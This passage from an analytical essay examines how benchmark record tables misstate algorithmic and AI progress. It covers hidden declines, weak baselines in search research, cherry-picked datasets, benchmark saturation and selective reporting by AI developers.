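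Their model uses the error rate R, the share of wrong answers, converted to log odds, log(R ÷ (1 − R)). On this scale an error rate of 50% is 0 and smaller error rates are negative. If d is the distance between one record and the next, the model for the tth improvement is

log(d) = α + β × log(t) + random error

The typical improvement is therefore e^α × t^β, which shrinks as t grows if β is negative. The model treats each benchmark's α as a draw from a common bell curve, so the estimate of α for a benchmark with only a few records also uses data from the other benchmarks.

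The average fitted values were −1.545 for α and −0.573 for β. If a benchmark's record error rate is 20%, the model's typical first improvement would lower it to 16.8%, while a typical tenth improvement would lower it only to 19.1%. The random error is large, so the 95% range for the error rate after that tenth improvement is about 14.1% to 19.9%, even before allowing for differences between benchmarks.

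Erdil and Sevilla tested the model on the 254 benchmarks with at least four record scores. They hid the last improvement on each benchmark and used the model to predict its size. The table compares the model's errors with those from always predicting no change.

| Forecast | Mean error, with large misses counting more | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 24.04% | 16.9% |
| Improvements shrink by a fixed proportion each time | 17.3% | 10.8% |
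| Improvements shrink as a power of t, as in the formula above | 16.93% | 10.61% |

The model clearly beat the forecast of no change, but that forecast was easy to beat. All 254 hidden results were improvements, so predicting no change was certain to be wrong every time, and almost any sensible guess above zero might have done better. For speedrunning, Erdil and Sevilla also compared the model with a stronger baseline, a weighted average of recent improvements. The model's error was 3.203%, against 3.319% for the average, a difference that was not statistically significant.

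The machine learning test also leaves out timing. It covers only the size of the next improvement, given that there is one, whereas a forecaster usually wants to know the score on a certain date. Erdil and Sevilla attempted this for speedrunning by simulating both the time between records and the size of each improvement. Their error eight weeks ahead was 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for predicting no change. They had too few records per benchmark to do the same convincingly for machine learning.

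Erdil and Sevilla interpret the slow shrinkage of improvements as a sign that machine learning benchmarks were far from their limits. In the speedrunning model, improvements add up to a finite total if β is below −1, so the record approaches a floor. The β estimated for machine learning was well above −1. But they suspect that most benchmarks have a lowest achievable error, for instance because some test answers are wrong, and they expect improvements to shrink faster near it. A model fitted to records far from this floor can't be used to estimate where it is.

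Another problem is that Papers with Code lacked most records, as Ott and colleagues' estimate implies. If two records are missing between two that are included, three small improvements look like one large one, and every later improvement gets too low a value of t. Both errors affect the estimate of how fast improvements shrink, and it is hard to know how much of the pattern they explain.

Erdil and Sevilla conclude that improvements ten times as large as the recent ones are rare, at most about one in fifty, but possible. The matrix multiplication series, which lies outside their data, had a much larger jump. The exponent fell by about 0.0015 between Alman and Vassilevska Williams's bound and the best bound of 2024. The first step of autumn 2026 lowered it by 0.113, about 75 times as much. Anyone extrapolating from the shrinking steps of the previous decades would have predicted another tiny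 improvement.

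## Later declines that the best-so-far line hides

The best-so-far line for the invented benchmark A omits the 80 from 2006 because a program from 2003 had already scored 60. Such a hidden decline can have several causes, and only some of them reflect poorly on the algorithms.

| Possible cause | How it could lead to the 80 | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The 2006 program usually scores about 60 but had an unlucky run | Repeated runs of the program range from 60 to 80 |
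| Another goal | The team wanted speed, generality or safety and accepted a higher penalty | The program does better than the old one on that goal |
| Weak baseline | The team compared its program only with the one from 2000 | The paper doesn't mention the 60 |
| Changed conditions | The team had a shorter time limit or stricter scoring rules | The 2003 program also gets worse under the new conditions |
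| Real loss of ability | The program is a new version of the 2003 one and has lost something that worked | It still does worse when both run many times under the same conditions |

A weak baseline explains why a team would publish a score of 80 as an advance, although it doesn't make the program worse. The new program is 20% better than its baseline, the program from 2000, which scored 100.

### Noise and changed conditions

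In *LLM regression testing*, Arnob (2026), an engineer at the software company Verne, measured how often noise alone looks like a decline. Arnob gave one language model the same 150 maths problems ten times without changing anything. The model's answers are partly random, so its accuracy ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. If each run had been a new version of the model, seven of the nine later versions would have scored below the best result up to that point.

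In 22% of pairs of runs, the scores differed by at least three points, but a paired test, which compares two runs problem by problem, didn't flag any of these differences as a real change. A record table contains only total scores, so readers can't run this test unless researchers also publish the individual answers.

When conditions change, old methods usually get different scores too. For example, *Keeping the Index Open* (2026), a study of recommendation programs, retrained six older programs after an error in its benchmark was corrected, and all six scored 0.016 to 0.039 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The programs' designs had not changed, so the benchmark must have caused the drop. Better tuning then raised the scores of four of the six by 0.009 to 0.040, about as much as the correction had lowered them.

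Without such a re-run, a dip is hard to interpret. Grace lists programs that analyse the grammar of sentences, with accuracies of 92.0% in 2005, 90.6% in 2007 and 93.2% in 2008. A best-so-far line would hide the 2007 dip. But Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose textbook is the source of the figures, warn that they are not directly comparable, so the dip may not be a real decline.

### Newer AI models that score below their predecessors

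*AutoLab* (2026) tests AI models on 36 long research and engineering tasks. It compares four pairs of older and newer models using the same harness, the software through which a model works on a task. Three of the newer models did modestly better than their predecessors. The fourth, Qwen 3.6 Plus, scored 0.09 lower than Qwen 3.5 Plus on average over three attempts, and 0.12 lower when only the best attempt counted.

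A change in the test can't easily explain this decline, because the other three pairs improved on the same test. Qwen 3.6 Plus still scored 0.88 on developing machine learning models, but scored zero or close to it in three other categories. It may have lost abilities that its predecessor had, or it may have worked badly with this harness. Running both models in a second harness would help separate these explanations.

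Test conditions are a more likely explanation for one larger drop. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.2% on a test with very long texts, down from 91.9% for Opus 4.6. The blogger believes Opus 4.6 used a very large budget for thinking before it answered, which Opus 4.7 doesn't support. Running Opus 4.6 with a smaller budget would test whether this explains the drop. Anthropic also advised users to re-tune their prompts and harnesses because Opus 4.7 takes instructions literally, so a benchmark that reuses the old prompts may understate its ability.

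Other apparent declines come from too little data. An early draft of *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reported that Opus 4.7 had fallen by 0.629 on a measure called advice restraint. That comparison used only four shared scenarios, and on properly matched data the newer model had improved. In a more reliable comparison, which used 159 matched scenarios, the newer of two Qwen models was 0.33 worse on advice restraint but only 0.03 worse overall.

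As the Qwen comparison shows, averages can also hide declines. Suppose an old model solves 80 of 100 problems, and a new one solves 70 of those 80 and 15 of the other 20. The score rises from 80 to 85, but the new model fails ten problems the old one solved. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found losses of this kind in updates that raised average accuracy. A best-so-far line drawn from the averages would show only an improvement.

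### Declines that stay visible in the SAT competitions

Grace's own analysis of the SAT competitions keeps its declines in view. Many industrial and handcrafted problems returned two years after their first use. For each one, Grace compared the best times in consecutive competitions:

ratio = fastest time in the later competition ÷ fastest time in the earlier one

The ratio can exceed 1 because the earlier winners' times don't carry over into the later figure. The analysis covers 189 problems from the competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011. On average, the later time was 0.65 of the earlier one, a reduction of 35% over two years, or 19% a year. Progress was much faster from 2009 to 2011, when the average ratio was 0.41, than from 2007 to 2009, when it was 0.75.

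The ratios for individual problems were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, but a few problems took two to ten times as long as before. A best-so-far rule would have changed every ratio above 1 to 1. Evenly spread ratios between 0 and 1 would average 0.5, so the slowdowns probably account for much of the difference between 0.5 and 0.65.

Slower computers can't explain slowdowns between 2007 and 2009, because the organisers used the same hardware in both years. A solver that was fast on a problem in 2007 may not have competed in 2009. The average omits the worst declines, because Grace excluded problems that no solver finished in the later competition. It also omits the largest improvements, where solvers finished a problem for the first time.

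The organisers also generate new random problems of the same types each year. For each type, Grace took the fastest time on each problem and found the 25th percentile, the time within which the quickest quarter of the problems were solved. Among types that had initially taken under a second, this time rose by 57% on average, and nearly all of them became slower. Types that had taken over 100 seconds took only 12% of their original time two years later.

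Grace warns that averaging the ratios understates progress. The method counts each problem's earlier time as one unit, so it gives too much weight to problems that solvers happened to finish unusually quickly the first time. Suppose two equally hard problems take 5 and 20 seconds in one competition, and 20 and 5 seconds in the next. The total is 25 seconds both times, but the ratios are 4 and 0.25, which average 2.1, so solvers seem to have become half as fast. The geometric mean is 1, which correctly shows no change.

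Sorting problems by their earlier times has a similar effect. A random type may fall into the fastest group partly because its problems happened to be easy one year, and the next set will then tend to take longer. So luck probably explains part of the 57% rise and part of the improvement among the slowest types.

### A decade of search papers without a trend

The best-known study of this problem concerns information retrieval, the field that develops search engines. Researchers in the field test programs on collections from TREC, a US series of evaluations. Each collection contains documents, search topics and human judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. In ad hoc retrieval, a program ranks the documents for each topic.

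The usual score is mean average precision, where higher is better. For each relevant document, the calculation takes the share of relevant documents from the top of the ranking down to that document, or zero if the program did not find it. If a topic has two relevant documents and a program ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and their mean, the average precision, is 0.75. The program's score is the mean of the average precision over all topics.

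Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) tabulated a decade of published scores in *Improvements That Don't Add Up*. *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a workshop paper by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, describes the method. They went through every paper from the SIGIR conference for 1998–2008 and the CIKM conference for 2004–2008, and found 108 (87 from SIGIR and 21 from CIKM) with ad hoc results on TREC's Ad-Hoc, Robust, Web or Terabyte collections. Ninety of the 108 mainly aimed to improve retrieval quality, so other goals such as speed can explain only a few of the low scores.

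They plotted the baseline and improved scores from each experiment, not just the record scores, against the year of publication and joined each pair with a line. Horizontal lines marked the best, upper-quartile and median scores of the programs originally entered at TREC.

The plot for the TREC 7 collection, which was typical of the ad hoc tasks, had no clear upward or downward trend. Many papers reported an improvement over their baselines, but the scores were no higher at the end of the decade than at the start. Only three papers reported any ad hoc score above that of the best automatic program in the original evaluation. Terrier, a free search program, scored 0.248 on TREC 7 and beat all but four of the results published since its release in 2005.

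Armstrong and colleagues attribute this mainly to weak baselines, which often scored below the median program from the original evaluation. Suppose the record is 0.33. One team raises a baseline from 0.20 to 0.23, and another raises a different one from 0.21 to 0.24. Both can truthfully report a statistically significant gain of about 15%, though neither result is near the record. Comparing results with the record was also difficult, because the 108 papers used 83 variants of 11 basic collections.

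The method detected progress on a TREC 2003 task that involved finding key web pages on a topic, where published scores kept improving. For ad hoc retrieval, a separate test gave the same result as the survey. In *Has Adhoc Retrieval Improved Since 1994?*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) ran five public search systems in 17 configurations on nine collections from 1994 to 2005. They compared the original TREC entries with these runs and found no overall improvement in either the median or the best entries.

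### Later checks of the search results

Part of the apparent stagnation came from comparing programs that had used different amounts of text. TREC topics have a short title, a longer description and an even longer narrative, and programs usually do better with more text. Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, noticed that the top line in the plots often came from a program that had used all three parts, while many papers had used only titles. They redrew the plots using only title-only results, including the best title-only TREC entry. On every collection they replotted, more than one published result beat that entry, and on two collections most did.

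Kharazmi and colleagues still found that weak baselines were a problem. They took 71 entries from TREC's 2009–2011 web search evaluations and applied nine techniques for making search results more varied. One technique significantly improved 95% of the weak entries but only one of the ten strong ones. Another made eight of the ten strong entries significantly worse. An improvement over a weak baseline is therefore poor evidence that a technique would improve the best existing program. They also checked seven papers on such techniques and found that none had used a strong baseline.

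Lin's *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* made the same criticism of neural networks for search in 2018. Lin compared two recent papers' results on Robust04, a TREC collection from 2004, with those of RM3, an older method that adds words from the top-ranked documents to the query and searches again. One paper's best neural model scored 0.2971, and a carefully tuned RM3 scored 0.2973. The other paper's best model scored 0.272, against 0.2991 for RM3. Lin suspects that researchers put too little effort into tuning baselines because a better baseline makes their own improvement look smaller.

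Two examples can't show how common the problem is. Yang, Lu and colleagues collected the best score and the baseline from 109 papers that had used Robust04 between 2005 and 2018 (*Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, 2019). A third of the baselines scored below the median TREC entry, as did the best results in 23% of the papers. Only six papers beat the best TREC entry. The highest score was from 2009, and no score from the following nine years came close.

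| Result on Robust04 | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Median title-only entry, TREC 2004 | 0.258 |
| Best entry, TREC 2004 | 0.333 |
| Best neural model among the 109 papers | 0.3278 |
| Best of all 109 papers, published in 2009 | 0.3686 |

A best-so-far line would correctly stay flat from 2009 to 2018, but readers couldn't tell from it whether researchers had abandoned the benchmark or were still publishing on it without beating the record. Some papers had other goals, such as efficiency, but Yang and colleagues consider their plot an accurate overview of the field's results on this collection.

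### Progress since 2019

The stagnation ended in January 2019, when the best score on a large passage-ranking benchmark rose from 0.281 to 0.359 within a week, according to *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020). The gain came from BERT, a language model trained on large amounts of text and then adapted to search. Lin soon withdrew the general scepticism about neural methods in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), written for a journal issue dated December 2019. The finding about earlier neural models still stood, because another team had replicated it with different software and more models.

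HyperAI's *Ad Hoc Information Retrieval On Trec Robust04* lists a score of 0.3876 on Robust04 for a newer neural model, above the 2009 record. The *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025) reports that all the top-scoring entries for news in TREC's 2024 evaluation of search across languages used generative language models for the final ranking.

Some newer programs score below much older ones, and one study shows how to test whether an outdated benchmark is the cause. On TREC-8, a collection from 1999, a ranking program based on BERT scored 0.2728, while the best automatic entry of 1999 scored 0.3303. Two other neural programs scored below the median of the 1999 entries. TREC's assessors had judged only documents that the original entries ranked highly, and all others counted as irrelevant. A new kind of program might therefore lose points for finding relevant documents that nobody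 had judged.

For *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022), Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin had assessors judge 3,842 more documents retrieved by the new neural programs and by old entries. Only 158 were relevant, and the ranking of all the programs hardly changed, so the old judgments did not cause the low scores. The neural programs were trained on a different collection and not tuned for TREC-8, so their scores don't show the best such methods can achieve.

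Weak baselines also persist in other fields. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) found that none of the papers it examined had shared the code for their baselines. In graph learning, two thirds of papers understate at least one older result. Ritzert cites the ENZYMES dataset, on which the state of the art has dropped, according to several papers.

### Charts that show the declines

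Several simple displays can show declines. The table applies them to benchmark A and includes 2008, a year without a new result, because one of the displays still changes that year.

| Display | 2000 | 2003 | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All results | 100 | 60 | 80 | none | 50 |
| Best so far | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Median of the last three results | 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
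| Best of the last three years | 100 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| Best of the last five years | 100 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 50 |
| New result minus standing record | none | −40 | +20 | none | −10 |

The simplest solution is to plot every result as a faint point behind the best-so-far line, which keeps all the data in view. The 2006 result then appears as a point at 80, above the line. If the papers give baselines, one can also draw a line from each baseline to its new result, as Armstrong and colleagues did. With the program from 2000 as its baseline, the 2006 paper appears as a line from 100 to 80, which does not reach the record of 60.

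A moving median shows what a typical recent program achieves. Until there are three results, it uses whatever results exist. A single bad result has little effect on it, so it doesn't get worse in 2006. This makes it suitable for noisy benchmarks with many results, but it will miss an isolated decline.

The best result within a recent window can get worse, but when it does depends on the length of the window. The three-year version rises to 80 in 2006, when the worse program appears. The five-year version rises only in 2008, when the 60 from 2003 becomes too old to count. Such a rise can also mean that nobody has tried the benchmark recently. The comparison between SAT competitions avoids this ambiguity because solvers attempted the same problems both times.

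The gap between each new result and the standing record is the most direct measure of a hidden decline:

gap = new score − best earlier score

On A, the gap in 2006 is +20, or 33% of the record. Positive gaps are common even among equally good programs, because the kth result has only a 1-in-k chance of setting a record. A single positive gap therefore means little, but a long run of large gaps suggests noise, work with other goals, or weak baselines.

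### A worse paper does not undo a better one

These declines don't matter if the question is what the best available program could do, because publishing a worse program doesn't erase a better one.

The reply is weaker if the question is how much progress a given amount of research produces, which is what Grace wanted to know. On Robust04, 103 of the 109 papers did not beat the best entry of 2004. The work behind those papers was part of the research input, even if some of it served other goals. A line that omits their results therefore makes research seem more productive than it was.

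The best-so-far line also relies on users being able to keep the old version and knowing when to use it. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) describes the common practice of switching to a newer version of a language model by changing only the model's name in the software, on the assumption that the new version is better at everything. Once the developer withdraws the old version, those users lose any ability that the new one lacks. Even while both are available, it is hard to choose between their answers. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* found no single signal, such as the new model's confidence, that reliably predicts which answers will get worse.

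## Which algorithm and benchmark pairs get reported

Researchers published the declines described so far, but many other scores never reach a record table. In the data behind Grace's rostering curve, for example, most of the 768 cells were empty. If the missing scores resemble the published ones, the gaps only make the curve less precise. But if researchers tended to leave out their bad scores, the curve is biased, and collecting more papers of the same kind won't correct it.

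### Why a cell is empty

Statisticians classify missing data by what the gaps depend on. Let R equal 1 if a score s appears in print and 0 if it doesn't. Let x stand for what anyone can know about the pair without seeing the score, such as the size of the benchmark and the year of the algorithm. The scores are missing at random if

P(R = 1, given s and x) = P(R = 1, given x)

This means that, among pairs with the same observed characteristics, good and bad scores are equally likely to be reported. If the chance of being reported still depends on the score s, the missing scores are "missing not at random", as happens with selective reporting.

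Suppose a team skips every instance with more than 100 nurses because its computer has too little memory. Whether a score is missing depends only on the instance's size, which is public, so the team's scores still give a fair picture of its performance on the smaller instances. If the team instead runs every instance but leaves out the high penalties, its published scores are too good for instances of any size. The two record tables could look identical, because the scores that would distinguish them are missing.

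The pattern of missing figures can be a reason for caution. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited a selection of 62 AI systems and found estimates of training computation for 43 and METR time horizons for 26. If the gaps were unrelated, about 18 systems would have both figures, but only seven do. All 35 open-weight systems, whose files anyone can download, have a computation estimate, and none has a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 lack a computation estimate, including every one released in 2026. A chart of time horizon against computation would therefore have only seven points, all for closed systems released before 2026.

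### How selective reporting creates a trend

In this invented example, lower penalties are better. A program from 2000 scored 100 on each of four benchmarks. In 2008 a team tested a new program on all four but published only the two scores that beat the old ones. The last two columns show the lines Grace's procedure would produce.

| Benchmark | Program of 2000 | Program of 2008 | Did the 2008 team publish? | Line from all scores | Line from published scores |
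|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 100 | 80 | Yes | Falls from 1 to 0.8 | Falls from 1 to 0.8 |
| E | 100 | 90 | Yes | Falls from 1 to 0.9 | Falls from 1 to 0.9 |
| F | 100 | 110 | No | Flat at 0.91 | None |
| G | 100 | 120 | No | Flat at 0.83 | None |

Both programs average 100 over the four benchmarks, so the new one is no better overall. On D and E alone, the average falls from 100 to 85, an apparent improvement of 15%. Plotting all eight scores gives two falling lines and two flat ones. With only the published scores, F and G have one result each, so Grace's rules remove them and only the two falling lines remain.

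When a benchmark has many other results, leaving out a score worse than the record has little effect on the best-so-far line. The distortion here comes from the two missing flat lines.

Selection by the earlier team, by contrast, makes progress look too slow. If that team published only the benchmarks on which its program did unusually well, an equally good program from 2008 will tend to score worse on them.

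### Which problems become benchmarks

The choice of problems and measures can skew reported progress before anyone runs a program. Grace notes that the best-known algorithmic problems may be those with unusually fast or slow progress. Qualities that are easy to measure may also improve faster than vaguer ones, especially when researchers use the measures to guide their work. For example, testing speech recognition in one specific setting is easier than finding out how many settings it works well in. Grace therefore expects well-defined measures to overstate the progress that people care about.

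Convenience also affects which data sets a benchmark collection includes. The UCR archive, a collection for testing programs that classify time series (measurements taken at successive moments), grew from 16 data sets in 2002 to 128 in 2018. Its maintainers, Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, acknowledge in *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) that it favours the lead researcher's own interests, such as insects, arrowheads and stars. It also favours data that a cheap scanner or camera can capture, and it excludes data sets that raise privacy problems. The Nottingham rostering collection probably has a similar bias, because it depended on organisations willing to share their data.

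A few benchmarks attract much of the work. Ott and colleagues found that, among language processing data sets with first recorded results in 2018, the most popular 22% were used in as many papers as all the others combined. They also compared 20 popular data sets from language processing and computer vision with 20 unpopular ones. Seven of the popular data sets had their own leaderboard, compared with none of the unpopular ones. Half of the popular data sets had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with a fifth of the unpopular ones.

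An analyst who looks for benchmarks with long series of results will mostly find those with strong backing, which also gain the most record scores by chance.

### Which benchmarks authors choose

Authors then choose among the benchmarks that exist. Their choices are extremely scattered in research on pruning, which removes parameters from a neural network to make it smaller. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) collected the results of 81 papers, nearly all published since 2010. The papers used 49 data sets and 132 network designs in 195 combinations, and the most common combination appeared in only 22 papers.

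Based on their counts, a record table with papers as rows and combinations as columns would have 15,795 cells. Fourteen combinations appear in at least four papers each and fill 139 cells in total. The other 181 each appear in one to three papers, so between 2% and 4% of all the cells would have a result.

More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter compared it with only one. When Blalock and colleagues plotted the results on the most common combinations, later methods did not consistently beat earlier ones. They concluded that it was hard to tell how much progress the field had made in three decades. These findings describe the field in 2020 and don't show that anyone hid bad results. The lack of a standard set of tests could by itself explain most of the missing comparisons.

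Being free to choose which data sets to report is still enough to mislead readers. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ran 13 forecasting methods on a common collection of data sets and ranked the methods on every subset of a given size. They then looked for the subset on which each method ranked highest.

| Data sets in the subset | Methods that could come first | Methods that could come in the top three |
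|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | not stated | 77% |

An author who chose which four data sets to report could make any of six of the 13 methods look best. Papers in this field typically use three to six data sets. Informer and TCN ranked anywhere from first to last on individual data sets, and a selective author could still put Informer first with five data sets and TCN first with six.

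These percentages measure the opportunity for cherry-picking, not how often it happens. They also come from only 13 methods, so if one more of the 13 could come first, the 46% would rise to 54%. Roque and colleagues use "cherry-picking" for accidental choices as well as deliberate ones, and an honest author who happens to test on a favourable subset adds the same misleading scores to a record table as one who chose it deliberately.

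Dau and colleagues showed that reporting results on only some data sets can make a bad idea look good. They invented a method that throws away the first quarter of every time series before comparing it with others. On 20 data sets from the UCR archive, its error rate was always lower than the standard method's, by up to 6.8 percentage points. On all 85 data sets in the archive before its last expansion, it won on 19 and lost or drew on 66, counting any gain of less than one point as a draw. On one data set outside the 20, its error rate was 23 points higher than the standard method's.

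A reader of the 20 results could not have discovered this. Dau and colleagues stress that authors may have good reasons for testing on a subset, and they praise one team for explaining that it chose 17 small data sets because its algorithm was slow. Which results that team is missing depends on data set size, and readers can take that into account.

### What AI developers leave out of release reports

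Companies that release AI models also choose which benchmarks to report, and their announcements have become a major source of scores. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025 and found 231 benchmarks. Of these, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most popular benchmark, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements they analysed, so in a table with a row for each announcement and a column for each benchmark, even the fullest column would be more than half empty. The fifteenth most popular appeared in 16.0%.

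Some of these gaps are easy to fill, because Baack and colleagues covered announcements but not the longer technical documents that often come with them, which may contain the missing scores. Benchmark turnover is a harder problem to solve. Of the benchmarks that developers highlighted in 2025, 71.9% were at most about three years old, so few of them could support a long progress curve.

One reason for the turnover is saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models score near the highest level reached and the differences between them are too small to be reliable. They take the gap between the best score and the fifth best, and compare it with the standard error, which is the typical size of a gap due to chance:

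saturation index = exp(−(gap ÷ standard error)²)

The index is close to 1 when chance could easily explain the gap and close to 0 when it couldn't. Among 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high.

That count depends heavily on how they calculate the standard error. To stop very large test sets from dominating, they treat a test as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions. If a test has 1,000 questions and the best and fifth-best models score 90% and 88%, their formula gives an index of 0.94, in the highest of their five classes. With the real number of questions, the index is 0.13, which they class as low. When they used the real number for all 60 benchmarks, only 18.3% stayed in the same class, although the ranking of the benchmarks changed little. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the finding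 that nearly half are saturated.

Saturation was somewhat more common among benchmarks over five years old (54.5%) than among those under two (42.9%), but the trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, though only eight of the 60 benchmarks had private questions. In the preprint of the study, Akhtar and colleagues also found almost no relation between saturation and how often a benchmark appears in developers' reports.

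Individual cases suggest that developers drop benchmarks once scores get high. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, or MATH-500, a mathematics test. Several leading models had already passed 90% on MMLU. Indian models do best on these same two tests. The omission may reflect saturation, but cost or marketing could also explain it.

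This kind of gap hides good scores instead of bad ones. If developers stop reporting MMLU scores for their strongest models, the benchmark's best-so-far line goes flat even though a new model might have set a record. A chart of the best result in the last year could even fall while AI was still improving, because most of the recent scores would come from weaker models.

There is some evidence against widespread strategic reporting. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a statistical model to estimate each AI model's general capability from its scores. The study made one estimate from benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported and another from the remaining benchmarks, then checked whether the two differed more than estimates from random halves of the data. It found no statistically significant sign that developers had optimised for the reported benchmarks or chosen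 them strategically. But a benchmark counted as reported if even one leading developer had published a score on it, so the test would probably miss a developer that skips a benchmark its rivals report.

### Which runs get published

Even on a benchmark that everyone uses, a developer can test many versions of a program and publish only the best result. The most thoroughly argued case concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors ask two anonymous AI models a question and vote for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings similar to Elo ratings in chess.

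*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies tested many variants of their models privately and published the score of only one. By their count, Meta tested 27 private variants between January and March 2025, just before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 in the same period. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard.

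The paper uses a simulation and real submissions to estimate the advantage of choosing the best of many variants. In the simulation, this raised the expected rating considerably, but the paper is inconsistent about how much. It gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. In the real submissions, two identical copies of one model received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

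LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the size of the simulated gain depends on the spread of the variants' ratings, which Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. The identical copies' ratings had margins of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is unremarkable. LMArena estimates that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in after the release.

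A rough calculation supports an effect of that size. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, chance moves a rating by about 6 points in either direction, and the highest-rated of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. On this scale, a 14-point lead means winning 52% of the votes.

The calculation applies only when the variants are equally good. If they differ, as the two larger ones may have, the developer keeps the one visitors prefer, and new votes won't remove its advantage. The published rating is then correct for the released model, but the record table shows one attempt where there were 27, and nobody can tell how much of the gain came from trying more often. LMArena regards helping developers find their best model as a benefit.

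LMArena also said that it publishes only the rating of the model a company releases, which prevents companies from advertising the highest score of an unreleased variant. The blogger Simon Willison correctly objected that companies can still test dozens of models, publish the one that did best and keep the other scores secret.

Selective reporting can even combine scores from different models in one row of a record table, so that no available model matches the whole row. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models on different benchmarks.

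Individual published scores are usually accurate. Epoch AI ran its own tests on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found that most developers' reported scores were close to its results. This comparison does not cover the runs and benchmarks that developers leave out.

### Which benchmarks the analyst keeps

The analyst makes the last selection. Grace removed benchmarks that could not show a change over time, which is natural for a chart. Each selection rule also affects how much progress the remaining lines show.

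| Grace's rule | What it removes or keeps | Probable effect on apparent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Drop benchmarks with fewer than two results | Removes benchmarks that nobody tried again and those where later failures went unpublished | Too high if teams publish successes more often than failures |
| Drop benchmarks with a perfect first score | Removes lines that could never fall | Average improvement too high, but the share of problems that programs can solve too low |
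| Drop benchmarks with results from a single year | Removes quick gains within the year, and benchmarks where later failures went unpublished | Could go either way |
| Leave out the 1984 score on Musa but divide by it | Removes the change between 1984 and the next result, and the years it took | Total fall too small, but yearly rate could go either way |
| Keep flat lines with two results | Keeps published failures, including those of teams with other goals | Lower than without them |

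The rule about perfect first scores affects the measured rate of improvement and the apparent level of ability differently. If programs solve half of all new benchmarks at the first attempt, scheduling software is working well, but none of those benchmarks can appear as a falling line. Including them could only have lowered the average improvement.

How a figure treats single results and flat lines matters most. Suppose that 80 benchmarks each have one early result. Later teams try to improve on 40 of them and succeed on 20, and they publish all the successes but only five of the failures. If the figure leaves out benchmarks with a single result, it has 25 lines, of which 20 fall. Progress then seems to appear on 80% of the plotted benchmarks, although only half of the attempts succeeded.

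Dropping the five flat lines as well would raise the share to 100%, so Grace was right to keep them. The stated reason, that a second result suggests somebody was working on the benchmark, fits this example. Drawing a flat line for every benchmark with only one result would be the opposite mistake. It would lower the share to 20 out of 80, or 25%, because nobody had tried to improve on half of the benchmarks.

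Later studies also filter the results they use. Ott and colleagues studied series of record scores on AI benchmarks, but included only series with at least five record scores over at least a year, which left 654 of their 3,765 benchmarks. They sorted these series by shape and found 460 with continuous growth, 378 that levelled off early and 241 that stagnated before a sudden rise. Because the filter excluded every benchmark on which nobody beat the first result, stagnation is probably much more common than these counts suggest.

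Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 developers' reports and kept only those that had a good leaderboard and appeared in at least five reports. They then added others from highly cited papers and targeted searches. The five-report minimum excludes benchmarks that developers tried once or twice and abandoned. Some of those may have saturated immediately, and others may have been too hard or too new, so it is unclear how excluding them affects the finding that 29 of 60 benchmarks are saturated.

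### Grace's advice on selection

Grace recommends relying more on assessments that people planned before they knew the results. For this reason, competitions are better than retrospective analyses, and problems that researchers chose early are better than ones they chose after some progress. Authors' motives also matter. One of the survey's sources on physics simulations seems to have been written to win support for such projects, so it probably highlights the ones that sped up most.

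In the survey's data on SAT solvers, performance in competitions improved by 5 to 15% a year, whereas in Marques-Silva's retrospective table the time on the problem design_1 fell by about 48% a year between the solvers Grasp (1996) and Chaff (2003). Faster computers and the different periods may explain part of the gap, but Grace notes that the problems in such retrospective surveys were chosen after the fact.

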